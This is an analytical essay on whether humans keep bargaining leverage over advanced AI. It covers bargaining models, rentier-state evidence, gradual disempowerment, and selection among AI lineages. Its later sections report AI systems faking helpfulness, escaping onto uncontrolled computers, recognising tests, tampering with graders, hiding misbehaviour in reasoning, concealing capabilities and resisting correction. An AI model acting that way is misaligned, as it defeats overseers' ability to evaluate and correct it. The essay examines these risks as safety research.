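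The zone lets people return to their old life if talks fail. In Mohseni's terms, Restrepo's workers then lose nothing, so δ is zero. Restrepo and Mohseni therefore agree more than it seems. People keep at least what they had before AI if they can go back to it, which requires keeping enough land and energy to live on.

### New kinds of work

People have found new work after every earlier wave of automation. Smith notes that nobody was a digital media marketer or a dance therapist in 1950. Acemoglu and Restrepo have modelled how new tasks can create demand for labour while machines take over old ones. If this continued forever, AI might always need people. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls new work "historically important but not automatic". Earlier machines could do only a few things, so new tasks usually went to people, but an AI that could learn any job could also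 learn the new ones.

Some work might stay human because customers want a person to do it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that such work, including live theatre and handmade goods, will rise in relative price. Restrepo is less sure that people will insist on a human. Few parents would refuse a much better AI doctor for their sick child just because it isn't human.

Even if people go on paying for human actors and therapists, this would give them little leverage over an AI that doesn't want those services. Such work would still let people earn a living from each other, which is worth a lot, as long as they kept the resources to do so.

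### Rival AIs

People might get better terms if several AIs competed for their help. In Mohseni's model, competing AIs bid up people's share until they get everything their help is worth. With the earlier numbers, this would raise their welfare to 0.86 at θ = 0.5. At θ = 0.8 it would still be only 0.55, because competition can't make people's help worth more than 20 per cent of the resources. The AIs might also not compete at all if they were copies of one model or if one company ran them.

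The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful. Thompson considers AIs that are too strong to punish, care nothing for people, and want something people produce, such as zinc. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, the local AI has a reason to take only some of their zinc. If they can't move, they will produce much less once an AI takes everything. Suppose the AI could take 100 units this year and 10 every year after that, or 40 every year. It would do better with 40 every year if it valued next year's zinc more than two-thirds as much as this year's. A patient AI would therefore leave people enough to keep them producing. Thompson warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could remove this restraint.

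In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. It can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so people can refuse to produce more than they need for themselves until the AI pays in advance.

Thompson shows that an AI could be selfish and very powerful and still not want to ruin people. But taxed people get nothing in return for their zinc and are worse off than if the AI had traded with them. They may also be worse off than if it had never existed. All three restraints work because the AI wants what people produce. If its own machines could mine zinc more cheaply, it might prefer to have the mine.

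### People as a cheap luxury

AI might make the economy so rich that people need only a tiny share of it to be as well off as before. In the model, raising *s* from 4 to 40 cuts that share from 25 to 2.5 per cent. Exchange can then keep people better off than before AI at higher levels of independence, provided that *x̄*, the share that keeps them working, also falls. The AI also doesn't need to care about people as much as it otherwise would. If *s* rose tenfold while the AI's capability rose from 10 to 100, the minimum α would stay at 0.80 instead of rising to 0.98.

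But a fully independent AI that didn't care about people would still lose a little by supporting them and gain nothing. Growth reduces how much the AI would have to care about people to support them, which could matter a great deal if developers manage to give AI some concern for people but not much. Mohseni doubts that people's needs can shrink as fast as an AI's uses for resources grow, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

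An AI whose own goals were limited would have even less reason to grudge people their share, but it might still resist correction because people who can correct it might change its goals. Mohseni therefore considers people who value both consumption and the ability to correct the AI. Suppose this control accounts for half of their welfare, no amount of consumption can compensate for losing it completely, and the AI can otherwise achieve its goal in full. If full control gives people a 20 per cent chance of correcting a strong AI, the AI needs an α of at least 0.29 to accept their control. If the chance is 80 per cent, it needs at least 0.62. An AI has to care more to accept more effective oversight, but how much more doesn't depend on its capability.

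### Why people don't trade with ants

People who expect AI to ignore or crush humanity often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, looking for leaks inside walls, and chasing other insects off crops. Grace estimates that a million ants could clean a small cafeteria's floor for about $5 a day in food, less than a human cleaner would charge. People don't hire ants because there's no way to tell them what the job is or that it pays. AI and people can talk to each other, so this obstacle wouldn't apply.

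Grace's argument is a good reason not to assume that the weak are useless to the strong. But ants can do things that people can't, and Grace accepts that people will at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to people. Grace adds that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. If people could talk to ants, they could offer the ants a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house, and wouldn't have to buy poison.

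Suppose people who want to build a house offer the ants living on the site honey to leave. Both sides would prefer that deal to a fight. But the ants might have been better off if nobody had built there, and they might agree to leave even without the honey. An AI could make people the same kind of offer for their land.

### Being left alone

An AI that didn't need people might also have no reason to bother them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AIs legal rights, such as the right to own property, so that they can pursue their goals openly. In the discussion below the essay, Barnett argues that as people become less important to the economy, harming them will become easier but also less useful. Few people today have any reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who don't control anything that gets in other people's way.

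Mohseni agrees that this could leave people as well off as before AI, but only if the AI doesn't want what they have. Hunter-gatherers are a discouraging example. They once lived on most of the world's habitable land, and farmers and states took nearly all of it. The newcomers usually wanted the land, whether or not they thought the people living on it were a threat.

Another forum user objected that AIs could threaten people with a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and then negotiate a payment for not causing it. Barnett replied that this probably still wouldn't leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth, and that people could still have a comfortable retirement. That is possible, but, as with the restaurant, the extra wealth doesn't guarantee it.

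An AI would be more likely to leave people alone if it needed little land and energy for its own goals, or had plenty of both elsewhere. AI companies are building systems to earn money and outdo their rivals, and both goals require more data centres and power.

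## Which people keep leverage when AI depends on only some of them

If an AI population needs electricians, that gives it a reason to pay electricians but not anyone else. It may not have to pay the electricians much, because there are so many of them. An AI would deal with particular people, some of them much easier to replace than others, although the bargaining model treats humanity as a single party.

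### Two repair crews and one machine maker

Suppose a data centre earns $1 million a month, but only if it has both a repair crew and a working cooling system. Two crews in town can each do all the repairs. Before AI, either crew would have earned $120,000 a month, but much of that work has since gone, and each could now earn at most $80,000 elsewhere. Only one company can maintain the cooling system, and it could also earn $80,000 elsewhere.

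If one crew asks for $300,000, the other can ask for $290,000 and take the job. They have a reason to keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $80,000, which leaves the data centre with $920,000. Nobody can undercut the cooling company. If it splits the gains from their deal evenly with the data centre, it gets $500,000. The data centre would earn nothing without repairs and nothing without cooling, so it depends on both equally, but it pays the cooling company more than six times as much as the crew.

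Mohseni proves a general version of this. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group ends up with only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs it. If one group has worse alternatives than the others, it can win the work and do slightly better than it would have without a deal. For instance, a crew that could earn only $60,000 elsewhere could charge just under $80,000, still well below what it earned before AI.

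The crews could avoid undercutting each other by bargaining together, as a union does, which would put them in the same position as the cooling company. This is much harder to arrange among thousands of crews in different countries. The proof also assumes that one group can do all the work. If the data centre needed both crews, neither would have to undercut the other. Skilled workers in the chip industry are in that position now, because there aren't enough of them to staff the new plants.

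### A small group that controls the chips

Mohseni also works through an example with three parties: an AI, an elite that controls the chips and their supply chain, and everyone else. The elite is 5 per cent of the population. Even if the AI cares about nobody, the elite remains better off than it was before AI until the AI can produce about 92 per cent of its output without human help.

Everyone else depends on the AI's alignment much sooner. When the AI could produce half its output alone, they are better off than before AI only if its alignment is at least 0.81 on the model's scale from 0 to 1. When it could produce 90 per cent alone, the threshold is 0.96. At the halfway point, average welfare rises once alignment reaches 0.73, so an AI at 0.75 would raise the average while leaving 95 per cent of people worse off.

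The gap between the two groups comes from two assumptions. Mohseni gives the elite more than twice as much bargaining power as everyone else combined, and assumes that in a breakdown the elite would lose 20 per cent of its earlier welfare and the others 80 per cent. If the others were as strong and as secure as the elite, they would need no goodwill from the AI at the halfway point. The example therefore shows what follows if controlling the chips brings power and safety, but it doesn't show that control brings either. Undercutting between suppliers is a good reason to expect the difference in power. The difference in safety is more of a guess, because the owners of chip plants could be the main targets in a conflict over chips.

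Some researchers have proposed governing AI by controlling chips and data centres. Mohseni agrees that this would preserve leverage over AI, but points out that the leverage would belong to whoever controlled them. An elected government might use it to get better terms for everyone, but a company might use it for its shareholders.

### Governments that live on oil

Governments that get most of their money from oil depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. Political scientists call such countries *rentier states*, and have long suspected that they are less democratic as a result. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested this with yearly figures for 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Each country had a score from 0 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. Ross checked whether countries that exported more oil and other fuels, relative to the size of their economies,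 had lower scores five years later than factors such as their income, religion and previous score would predict.

Ross estimated that fuel exports worth about 45 per cent of the economy, as in Nigeria and Kuwait, lower a country's democracy score by 1.5 points. Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This would make sense if the effect comes from rulers not needing people, because farms employ many more workers than oil wells do for the same value of exports. Oil also had a larger effect in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income were $800, and by 0.16 if it were $8,000.

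Ross also looked for reasons why oil might make countries less democratic. A government with oil money can tax people less, so they have less reason to demand a say in its spending. It can also buy off opponents or pay for a larger army. Countries that relied more on ordinary taxes were more democratic a year later, but allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, though exporters of other minerals spent less.

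Countries with oil may differ from other countries in ways that nobody has measured. When Ross allowed for lasting differences by, in effect, comparing each country with itself over time, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo argued that such differences had misled earlier researchers. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they found no evidence that oil and minerals hold back democracy.

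Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. They attributed the change to the events of the 1970s, which let governments in developing countries capture the income from their oil. This fits the theory well, since oil can free a government from needing its citizens only if the government gets the money.

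The effect also seems to work in reverse. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Some of that would probably have happened anyway, because democracy was spreading in many places. But their democracy scores also rose by 9 percentage points relative to other countries after 15 years, and by about 20 points among the larger producers.

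People can lose political influence without becoming poorer. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, found that major resource discoveries since 1950 had raised incomes and education and reduced infant deaths, while weakening democratic institutions. But *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning showing that Latin American countries with oil have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. On balance, the evidence suggests that a government that stops needing its citizens' money often gives them less say, but may still look after them.

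### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five coauthors made a similar but broader argument. In Mohseni's summary, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. A company that needs workers has to pay them enough to live on, and a state that needs soldiers and taxpayers has to keep them reasonably healthy and loyal. Once machines do each of these jobs better or more cheaply, the pressure to look after people weakens. Kulveit and coauthors call the result *gradual disempowerment*, because people could lose control of their society bit by bit without any AI trying to seize it.

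The argument is less obvious for culture than for wages. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the cultural argument a great point, though it criticises much of the theory. In the past, a society whose beliefs made its people sick or unproductive fell behind its rivals. If machines did the work, a society could adopt such beliefs and stay just as rich and well defended. People might still reject the beliefs because they disliked the consequences, but competition from healthier societies would no longer help eliminate those beliefs.

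In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. A school, for example, partly pays for itself when its pupils grow up and pay taxes. A government that got its money from AI would lose that reason to fund schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because AI won't run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers whom even an oil-rich ruler needs.

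Outcomes vary widely in Drago and Laine's own examples. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had similar oil and gas income per person, and each had the same autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of revolt. The rulers needed people not to rebel, even though they didn't need most people's work. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a ruler with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

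Norway did better still, remaining one of the most democratic countries in the world with an oil fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil, which suggests that institutions built while a government needs its people can survive after it comes to need them less.

Evidence on whether employers already need less human labour is mixed. Employment figures are hard to interpret because companies also hire fewer people when the economy is weak, and workers can keep their jobs while losing bargaining power, as the repair crews did. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If the share from AI companies rose to such levels,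 governments would depend much less on taxing people's wages. But the share would also rise if governments were successfully taxing AI to support everyone, so it measures what governments depend on rather than how well people are doing.

### Votes, property and people who don't work

Unlike America's working horses, people can still own things when nobody needs their work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if wages disappeared and AIs were not paid, all income would go to the human owners of companies, machines and land. If AIs did earn money, governments could tax it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly suggests taxing and redistributing the assets of "A-corps", a proposed legal form for AI agents, to address the worry that they would accumulate much of the world's wealth. It leaves other kinds of disempowerment to politics.

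*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether heads of state and of the leading AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were honest with them, since they would hear about the danger in time and are few enough to agree on a response. The essay concludes that, unless AI is misaligned, a small number of people are much more likely to end up with power than everyone is to lose it. This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but, as the essay accepts, it doesn't reassure people who own nothing and live on a wage.

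Taxes could help that person, if those in power were willing to collect them. Most rich countries already spend a great deal on pensioners and children, whose work nobody currently needs, although children will work later, and pensioners vote and have usually paid for their pensions in some way. People who are too ill ever to work are a better test, and many countries support them too, because other people care about them and the law gives them rights. So people can be looked after without being needed. But the voters who approve this support know that they could fall ill themselves, and a small group that owned most of the AI might have less sympathy for people who had lost their jobs to it.

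Votes and property rights also need people to enforce them. A president who loses an election needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate if he or she is to stay in office, and they sometimes refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed the president, nobody would be left to refuse. Law can outlast the usefulness of most people's labour, as it has in Norway, but it would be much less secure if the people who enforce it were no longer needed either.

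People may have plenty of time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow loss of influence would be easier to notice and correct than a sudden seizure of power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If a political backlash or a chip shortage slowed that progress, people would keep their leverage longer. But people who are losing influence slowly may find it harder to fight back each year, so the best time to respond could come before most of them feel any loss.

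### When AI remains a tool

People who hope that humans and AI will need each other are treating AI as a partner with aims of its own. Mohseni notes that if AI only does what its owners want, the bargaining model still applies, with the people who control the AI in its place. Alignment then means how much those people care about everyone else, and independence means how much of what they want they could get without everyone else's help.

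Human owners may be more generous than an uncaring AI, because they have friends and relatives who don't own any AI, and many of them want the public to like them. They may also be easier to satisfy, since someone who can already buy anything they want gives up little by paying higher taxes. But some people want power over others, and money can't satisfy two rivals who each want to be in charge. Owners who compete with each other might also feel they can't spare anything.

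An AI that reliably obeyed its owner could make things worse for everyone else. Company heads and rulers now depend on staff who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order. Solving the problem of getting AI to do what its owner wants would let them replace those staff with obedient machines, which would remove one of the main restraints on them.

Owners would still need the public as customers as long as they made their money by selling to ordinary people. Drago and Laine doubt this would last, because companies with AI could trade mostly with each other and with governments. A mining company could sell metal to a robot maker, which could sell robots back to the mine, and both could grow without selling anything to households. The owners of both companies would profit greatly, but their workers and former customers would have to rely on whatever votes, property and goodwill they had left.

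## Whether selection among AI systems favours those that benefit people

Even an AI population that depends heavily on people may consist of systems that gain nothing by helping them. Suppose two families of AI systems run on the same power grid. One spends a tenth of its earnings on medical care for the grid's engineers and the rest on making more copies of itself, while the other spends everything on copies. The engineers keep the power on for both. If the two families start out the same size, the helpful one will make up about a quarter of the total after ten rounds of copying, even though both still need the engineers as much as they did at the start.

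Lo and Zhao build their model around this problem. All the systems share the benefit when one of them helps people, so helping can spread only if people treat helpful systems better than the others, much as a soybean plant favours its more helpful nodules. The model defines alignment by behaviour, so "helpful" is a better word here than "aligned".

### Helpfulness as insurance

Copies of an AI model share the same weights and often the same data centres, so a single failure can stop them all. Lo and Zhao call a group of copies that inherit the same behaviour a *lineage*, which goes through a new round of training and deployment every three months to a year. In a normal round, a copy that helps people produces a fraction *c* fewer new copies than one that doesn't. Each round also has a probability *p* of a disaster that hits the whole lineage, such as a fault in the shared weights or a failed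 power supply, after which copies survive only if somebody repairs them.

People can do these repairs and choose which copies to repair. *Targeting* means giving help or resources to AI systems that benefit people and not to the others. The number *s* measures how accurately people do this. They repair a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so they make no mistakes when *s* is 1 and repair both kinds equally often when *s* is ½.

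Suppose a disaster strikes in one round in 50, helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources, people target perfectly, and AI can't repair itself. The table shows five lineages over 49 normal rounds and then a disaster. The numbers are scaled so that a lineage that never helps has 100 copies just before the disaster.

| Share of copies that help people | Size before the disaster | Size after the disaster |
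| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 61 | 6.1 |
| 20% | 37 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| All | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The lineage that never helps is the largest until the disaster destroys it. The lineage whose copies all help survives unharmed, but helping had already left it tiny. The lineage that does best has a fifth of its copies helping. Similarly, a farmer might plant part of the land with a crop that yields less but survives a drought, though the copies, unlike the farmer, don't have to plan this.

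If people repair AI systems but give them no extra rewards in normal rounds, selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>)/(2*s* − 1)

Here *h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub> is AI's capacity to repair itself divided by people's capacity to repair it. If the result is negative, no helpful behaviour survives, and if it is above 1, every copy helps. The formula has three parts:

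- *p*/*c* is the *hedge*, or the value of helping as insurance. It is large when disasters are common and helping is cheap. In the example it is 0.02/0.10, or 20 per cent.
- The middle term is *leakage*, which comes from repairs that people give to unhelpful copies by mistake. If people are 95 per cent accurate, leakage lowers the share from 20 per cent to about 15.
- The last term is *substitution*, which comes from repairs that AI can do without people. If people are 95 per cent accurate and AI can do a tenth as much repair as they can, the share falls to about 4 per cent.

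If targeting is less than about 86 per cent accurate, selection favours no helpful behaviour. Even with perfect targeting, no helpful behaviour survives once AI's capacity to repair itself reaches about a fifth of people's capacity to repair it. The incentive to help people can therefore disappear long before AI can replace them.

These thresholds may be too generous, because they assume that each copy in a lineage acts independently, and copies with the same weights often behave alike. Lo and Zhao also consider the case where all the copies do the same thing in any given round. The lineage then can't spread its risk by having some copies help while others don't, so selection favours either always helping or never helping. With the numbers in the example, it favours always helping only if people are more than 99.4 per cent accurate. Even perfect accuracy isn't enough once AI can do 0.6 per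 cent as much repair as people.

Rewarding helpful systems in normal rounds works much better. If the extra reward makes up for the resources used by helping, selection favours lineages whose copies all help, however rare disasters are. At 95 per cent accuracy, a bonus of about 11 per cent of a copy's usual resources would make up for a loss of 10 per cent. The bonus has to exceed the loss because some of it goes to the wrong systems. This is the most hopeful result in the model, since people already pay for AI that is useful to them, but they have little reason to pay extra for a service that mainly benefits strangers.

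### How helping people stops paying

An AI lineage could spend resources on repairing itself instead of on helping people. In the example, a lineage that has a tenth of its copies help people gives up 1 per cent of its resources and gets a tenth of its copies repaired after a disaster. If spending that 1 per cent on spare chips and repair robots would save more copies, selection favours self-repair instead. In the model this switch is sudden. Helpful behaviour stays at its old level until self-repair becomes the better use of resources, then drops to zero. Monitoring only how helpful the systems are would therefore give no warning, and the price of repair robots would be a better indicator.

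AI can also outgrow the people who repair it without getting any better at repairs. Suppose AI can at first do 5 per cent as much repair per copy as people can. If the number of copies then quadruples and the number of human repairers doesn't change, each copy can expect only a quarter as much human help. AI's repair capacity per copy rises to 20 per cent of people's, and helping people is then barely worthwhile for AI. This *dilution* matters for repairs that people have to make one machine at a time, such as replacing a failed chip, but not for a software patch that fixes every copy at once. It is permanent only if AI can keep growing without human repairs. Otherwise disasters keep reducing the AI population, and helping people can become worthwhile again.

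People might also stop targeting their help. Checking which systems deserve it takes work, while everyone gains from the more helpful AI that results. For example, a hospital that skips the checks can buy the same improved systems as one that does them. Lo and Zhao show that if the benefits are equally shared, people who target leave fewer descendants than people who don't, until nobody targets and helpful AI disappears. That would take many human generations, but hospitals and companies could copy each other's shortcuts within a few years.

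Targeting can last if people who target keep some of the benefit, but only if enough people do it. Suppose, in the insurance example, some people target perfectly and the rest repair systems at random. AI systems then gain from helping only if more than 71 per cent of people target. Below that level, people who check carefully do extra work without changing anything. Well above it, each extra person who targets makes AI more helpful, which makes targeting more worthwhile. Soybeans don't face this difficulty, because a plant that sanctions a bad nodule saves its own resources.

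### Whether a little help is enough

Selection might favour some helpful behaviour but too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful copies make the human population grow faster, that unhelpful copies make it grow more slowly or shrink, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people. If there is no limit to how strong they get, and AI can outgrow people without their help, people survive only if the share of helpful behaviour exceeds

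*β*<sub>−</sub> / (*β*<sub>+</sub> + *β*<sub>−</sub>)

where *β*<sub>+</sub> measures the good that helpful behaviour does and *β*<sub>−</sub> the harm that unhelpful behaviour does. If the two are equal, more than half of AI's behaviour has to be helpful. A fifth would be enough only if helpful behaviour did more than four times as much good as unhelpful behaviour did harm.

This result relies on the assumption that AI systems harm people whenever they aren't helping them, which might not be true of a system that used energy and land nobody else wanted.

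In the model, people are protected from extinction if AI depends completely on them for repairs and the harm it can do is limited. As the human population shrinks, it can do fewer repairs, so disasters destroy more of the AI population and people can recover. In one simulation, AI grew and people declined until disasters cut AI back. People then recovered, and AI began to grow again. But the proof doesn't establish a minimum human population above zero, so it doesn't rule out a decline from which a real society couldn't recover.

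When AI can do some of its own repairs, the outcome may depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that started identically and differed only in when disasters occurred. In 52 per cent of them, helpful behaviour reached the level people needed within ten human generations, after which the human population kept growing.

In the simulation, early disasters for AI benefited people. In one run that went well, AI suffered five disasters in the first human generation. These slowed its growth, giving the human population time to expand and offer more repairs, which made helping people more worthwhile for AI. In a run that went badly, AI suffered only one disaster in that time and multiplied so fast that the human population began to decline before helpful behaviour was common enough to save it. The figure of 52 per cent reflects the numbers chosen for the simulation, so it isn't a forecast.

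### Why harsher penalties can backfire

For now, people can also influence selection more directly, by penalising unhelpful systems. But a lineage can avoid the penalty without becoming helpful. Lo and Zhao compare becoming helpful with staying unhelpful despite the penalty, spending resources to look helpful, and spending resources to run on computers that people don't control.

Suppose helping uses 10 per cent of a system's resources, faking helpfulness uses 15 per cent, and escaping uses 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge a tenth of the helpful systems and a tenth of the openly unhelpful ones, and they never catch the fakers. The table shows how many new copies each kind makes for every 100 that an unhelpful system would make if there were no penalty.

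| Penalty | Carries on regardless | Helps | Fakes | Escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 91.0 | 89.1 | 85 | 80 |
| 30% | 73.0 | 87.3 | 85 | 80 |
| 90% | 19.0 | 81.9 | 85 | 80 |

Helping comes out ahead only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A 10 per cent penalty is too mild to make helping worthwhile. At 90 per cent, faking does better, because evaluators sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake and a harsher penalty makes those mistakes more damaging.

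Harsh penalties can sometimes help, though. If evaluators misjudged 5 per cent of systems instead of 10, selection would favour helping at any penalty above about 11 per cent. If faking took less effort than helping, no penalty would work. Improving evaluation and making faking harder would therefore do more good than increasing the penalty.

People may also lose the ability to impose penalties. Lo and Zhao consider a population in which some people can manage without AI. These people do 30 per cent worse in normal times, but only they survive a serious AI failure. If such failures happen in one human generation out of ten, selection keeps about a third of people independent. Suppose people could impose a penalty of 50 per cent if everyone were independent, and the penalty shrinks in proportion to the share who are. With a third independent, the penalty is about 17 per cent, which is enough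 in the example above. If AI fails half as often, the penalty falls to about 8 per cent, which is too mild. More reliable AI could thus weaken people's control over it without anyone choosing to give that control up.

Mohseni derives a simpler condition. Suppose that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and that aligned variants leave a share *x*<sub>a</sub> to people while misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources. Misaligned variants then invade an aligned population if

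*σq* < *x*<sub>a</sub>

For example, suppose aligned variants leave people 20 per cent of what they have, while monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30 per cent of what those have. The misaligned variants then lose an average of 15 per cent, which is less than the aligned ones give up, so they displace the aligned ones. If nobody makes mistakes, fakes or escapes, Lo and Zhao's model gives the same rule that the penalty has to be larger than the loss from helping.

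If AI systems do the monitoring, the outcome depends on how many of them are already misaligned. Suppose that aligned variants still leave people 20 per cent of their resources, and that monitors, if all were aligned, would catch 80 per cent of misaligned variants and take half the resources of each one caught. Misaligned variants then die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more than half.

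Even when all AI systems care about people, each would prefer that another system do the giving, since people's welfare matters to all of them whoever provides it. The most caring systems give first and therefore grow more slowly. Some systems may care so little that, acting alone, they would leave people no better off than before AI. Mohseni proves that if there is even one such system, people's share eventually falls to the level that gives them their pre-AI welfare, or below it, even if another system cares a great deal.

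Selection could make people worse off earlier on Mohseni's path from dependent to independent AI. If most systems start out highly aligned, people's welfare falls below its pre-AI level three-quarters of the way along the path when the mix of systems never changes, but less than a third of the way along when selection is fast.

### Judging systems that recognise a test

Everything so far depends on people's ability to tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones. In the insurance example, people's mistakes were random, but a system that recognises a test can bias them in its favour. Suppose people never turn away a helpful copy, but one unhelpful copy in six recognises the test and passes it. With the same disasters and costs as before, selection would favour almost no helpful behaviour.

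Evidence from 2026 suggests that this is a serious problem. Lo and Zhao cite an evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators later worked out what the agents had been doing, which is somewhat reassuring, but a developer needs the grade to be right when choosing which model to copy.

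A test can also become less accurate because developers train against it. In a 2025 experiment that Lo and Zhao describe, researchers penalised AI systems for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the systems learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it, which is similar to the faking in the model.

Evaluators may find it just as hard to judge how capable an AI is. Mohseni considers a case in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If evaluators detect concealment 40 per cent of the time, such an AI benefits from hiding its ability as long as it gives up less than 60 per cent of what it would gain by continuing to run. This applies to aligned systems too, since they may expect to do good if they keep running. If highly capable systems are fairly rare, all of them hide their ability, so an AI that does this isn't necessarily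 misaligned.

Selection should therefore work best for help whose results people can see, such as restoring power after a blackout, and work poorly for qualities such as honesty, which matter most when nobody can check.

### Breeding AI instead of leaving it to nature

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI systems selfish and hungry for power. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development is more like domesticating animals. Dog breeding is also natural selection in the broadest sense, but many breeds are gentle and obedient because people stop aggressive dogs from breeding. People control AI's reproduction too. For example, developers built GPT-5, and GPT-4 didn't produce it by copying itself.

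Hendrycks expects competition between companies to override people's preferences. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer in a competitive market, because passengers wanted safety and regulators insisted on it. Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and nobody fully understands how it works. But people bred tame animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although breeding also occasionally produced poisonous potatoes.

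This is a good objection to the idea that selection must make AI selfish. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry accepts that Darwinian selection is proven to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in living things, so the dispute is about whether AI undergoes that kind of selection. The objection is weaker against Lo and Zhao, whose model also lets people reward helpful systems and penalise the others. Breeding is selection in which people control the copying and can tell which individuals have the traits they want. That can be harder to tell with AI, because flattery like GPT-4o's is easier to miss than a dog's biting.

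Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI would already have to be selfish to deceive its breeders, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also doubt that it could build up over many generations without designers noticing. But the faking in Lo and Zhao's model requires no intention to deceive. If a variant happens to score well without being helpful, developers will copy it, and the next generation will contain more like it.

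Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either. An army could breed AI to be as lethal as possible, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and people have bred fighting dogs that sometimes attack their owners. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. They suggest that highly intelligent systems might then plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That isn't very reassuring, because the systems would choose by their own standards, which might disregard people's interests.

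Helpful traits could fade once people lost control, although perhaps slowly at first. Suppose that people stop rewarding help, that helping then reduces a lineage's relative growth by 5 per cent each round, and that AI goes through 50 rounds in a human generation. Over that generation, a lineage that always helped would shrink to about 8 per cent of its former size relative to one that never did. But if unhelpful lineages were rare at first, the overall population would change much less in that time. In three cases that Lo and Zhao simulated, helpful behaviour averaged at least 87 per cent over the first human generation, though it would eventually fall to between 20 and 48 per cent. People could easily mistake this delay for proof that the AI would always remain helpful.

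### Numbers nobody has measured

Lo and Zhao had no data from which to estimate how often a whole AI lineage fails, how many resources it takes to help people, or how accurately people target. To see how much these unknowns matter, they drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. With no rewards and no self-repair, selection favoured enough helpful behaviour for human survival in 2.4 per cent of the combinations. A reward worth 20 per cent of a system's normal resources raised this to 36 per cent. When they assumed more frequent disasters, help that took fewer resources, better targeting and a lower requirement for survival together, the figure was 99.7 per cent. None of these figures is a probability, and they vary too widely for anyone to predict from the model whether people would survive.

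Selection in the model is also slow. In the simulations of what happens after people lose control, helpful behaviour typically took between 600 and 2,200 rounds of training to come close to its long-run level. At two rounds a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years, and developers will have redesigned their systems many times by then. The model also measures human welfare only by population size.

We should therefore give little weight to thresholds such as 86 per cent accuracy. The direction of each effect is more credible, because it follows from simple arithmetic about who loses and who gains. If an AI system loses something by helping people, and people treat all systems alike, helpful systems will become a smaller share of all systems.

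### Whether the slower partner gets the better deal

Biologists usually expect faster evolution to be an advantage, at least between enemies such as parasites and their hosts, and call this the Red Queen effect. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that in a mutualism the slower-evolving species is likely to get more than its share of the benefits. If this finding applies to humans and AI, it might favour people, because AI goes through somewhere between 25 and 120 rounds of training and deployment in one human generation.

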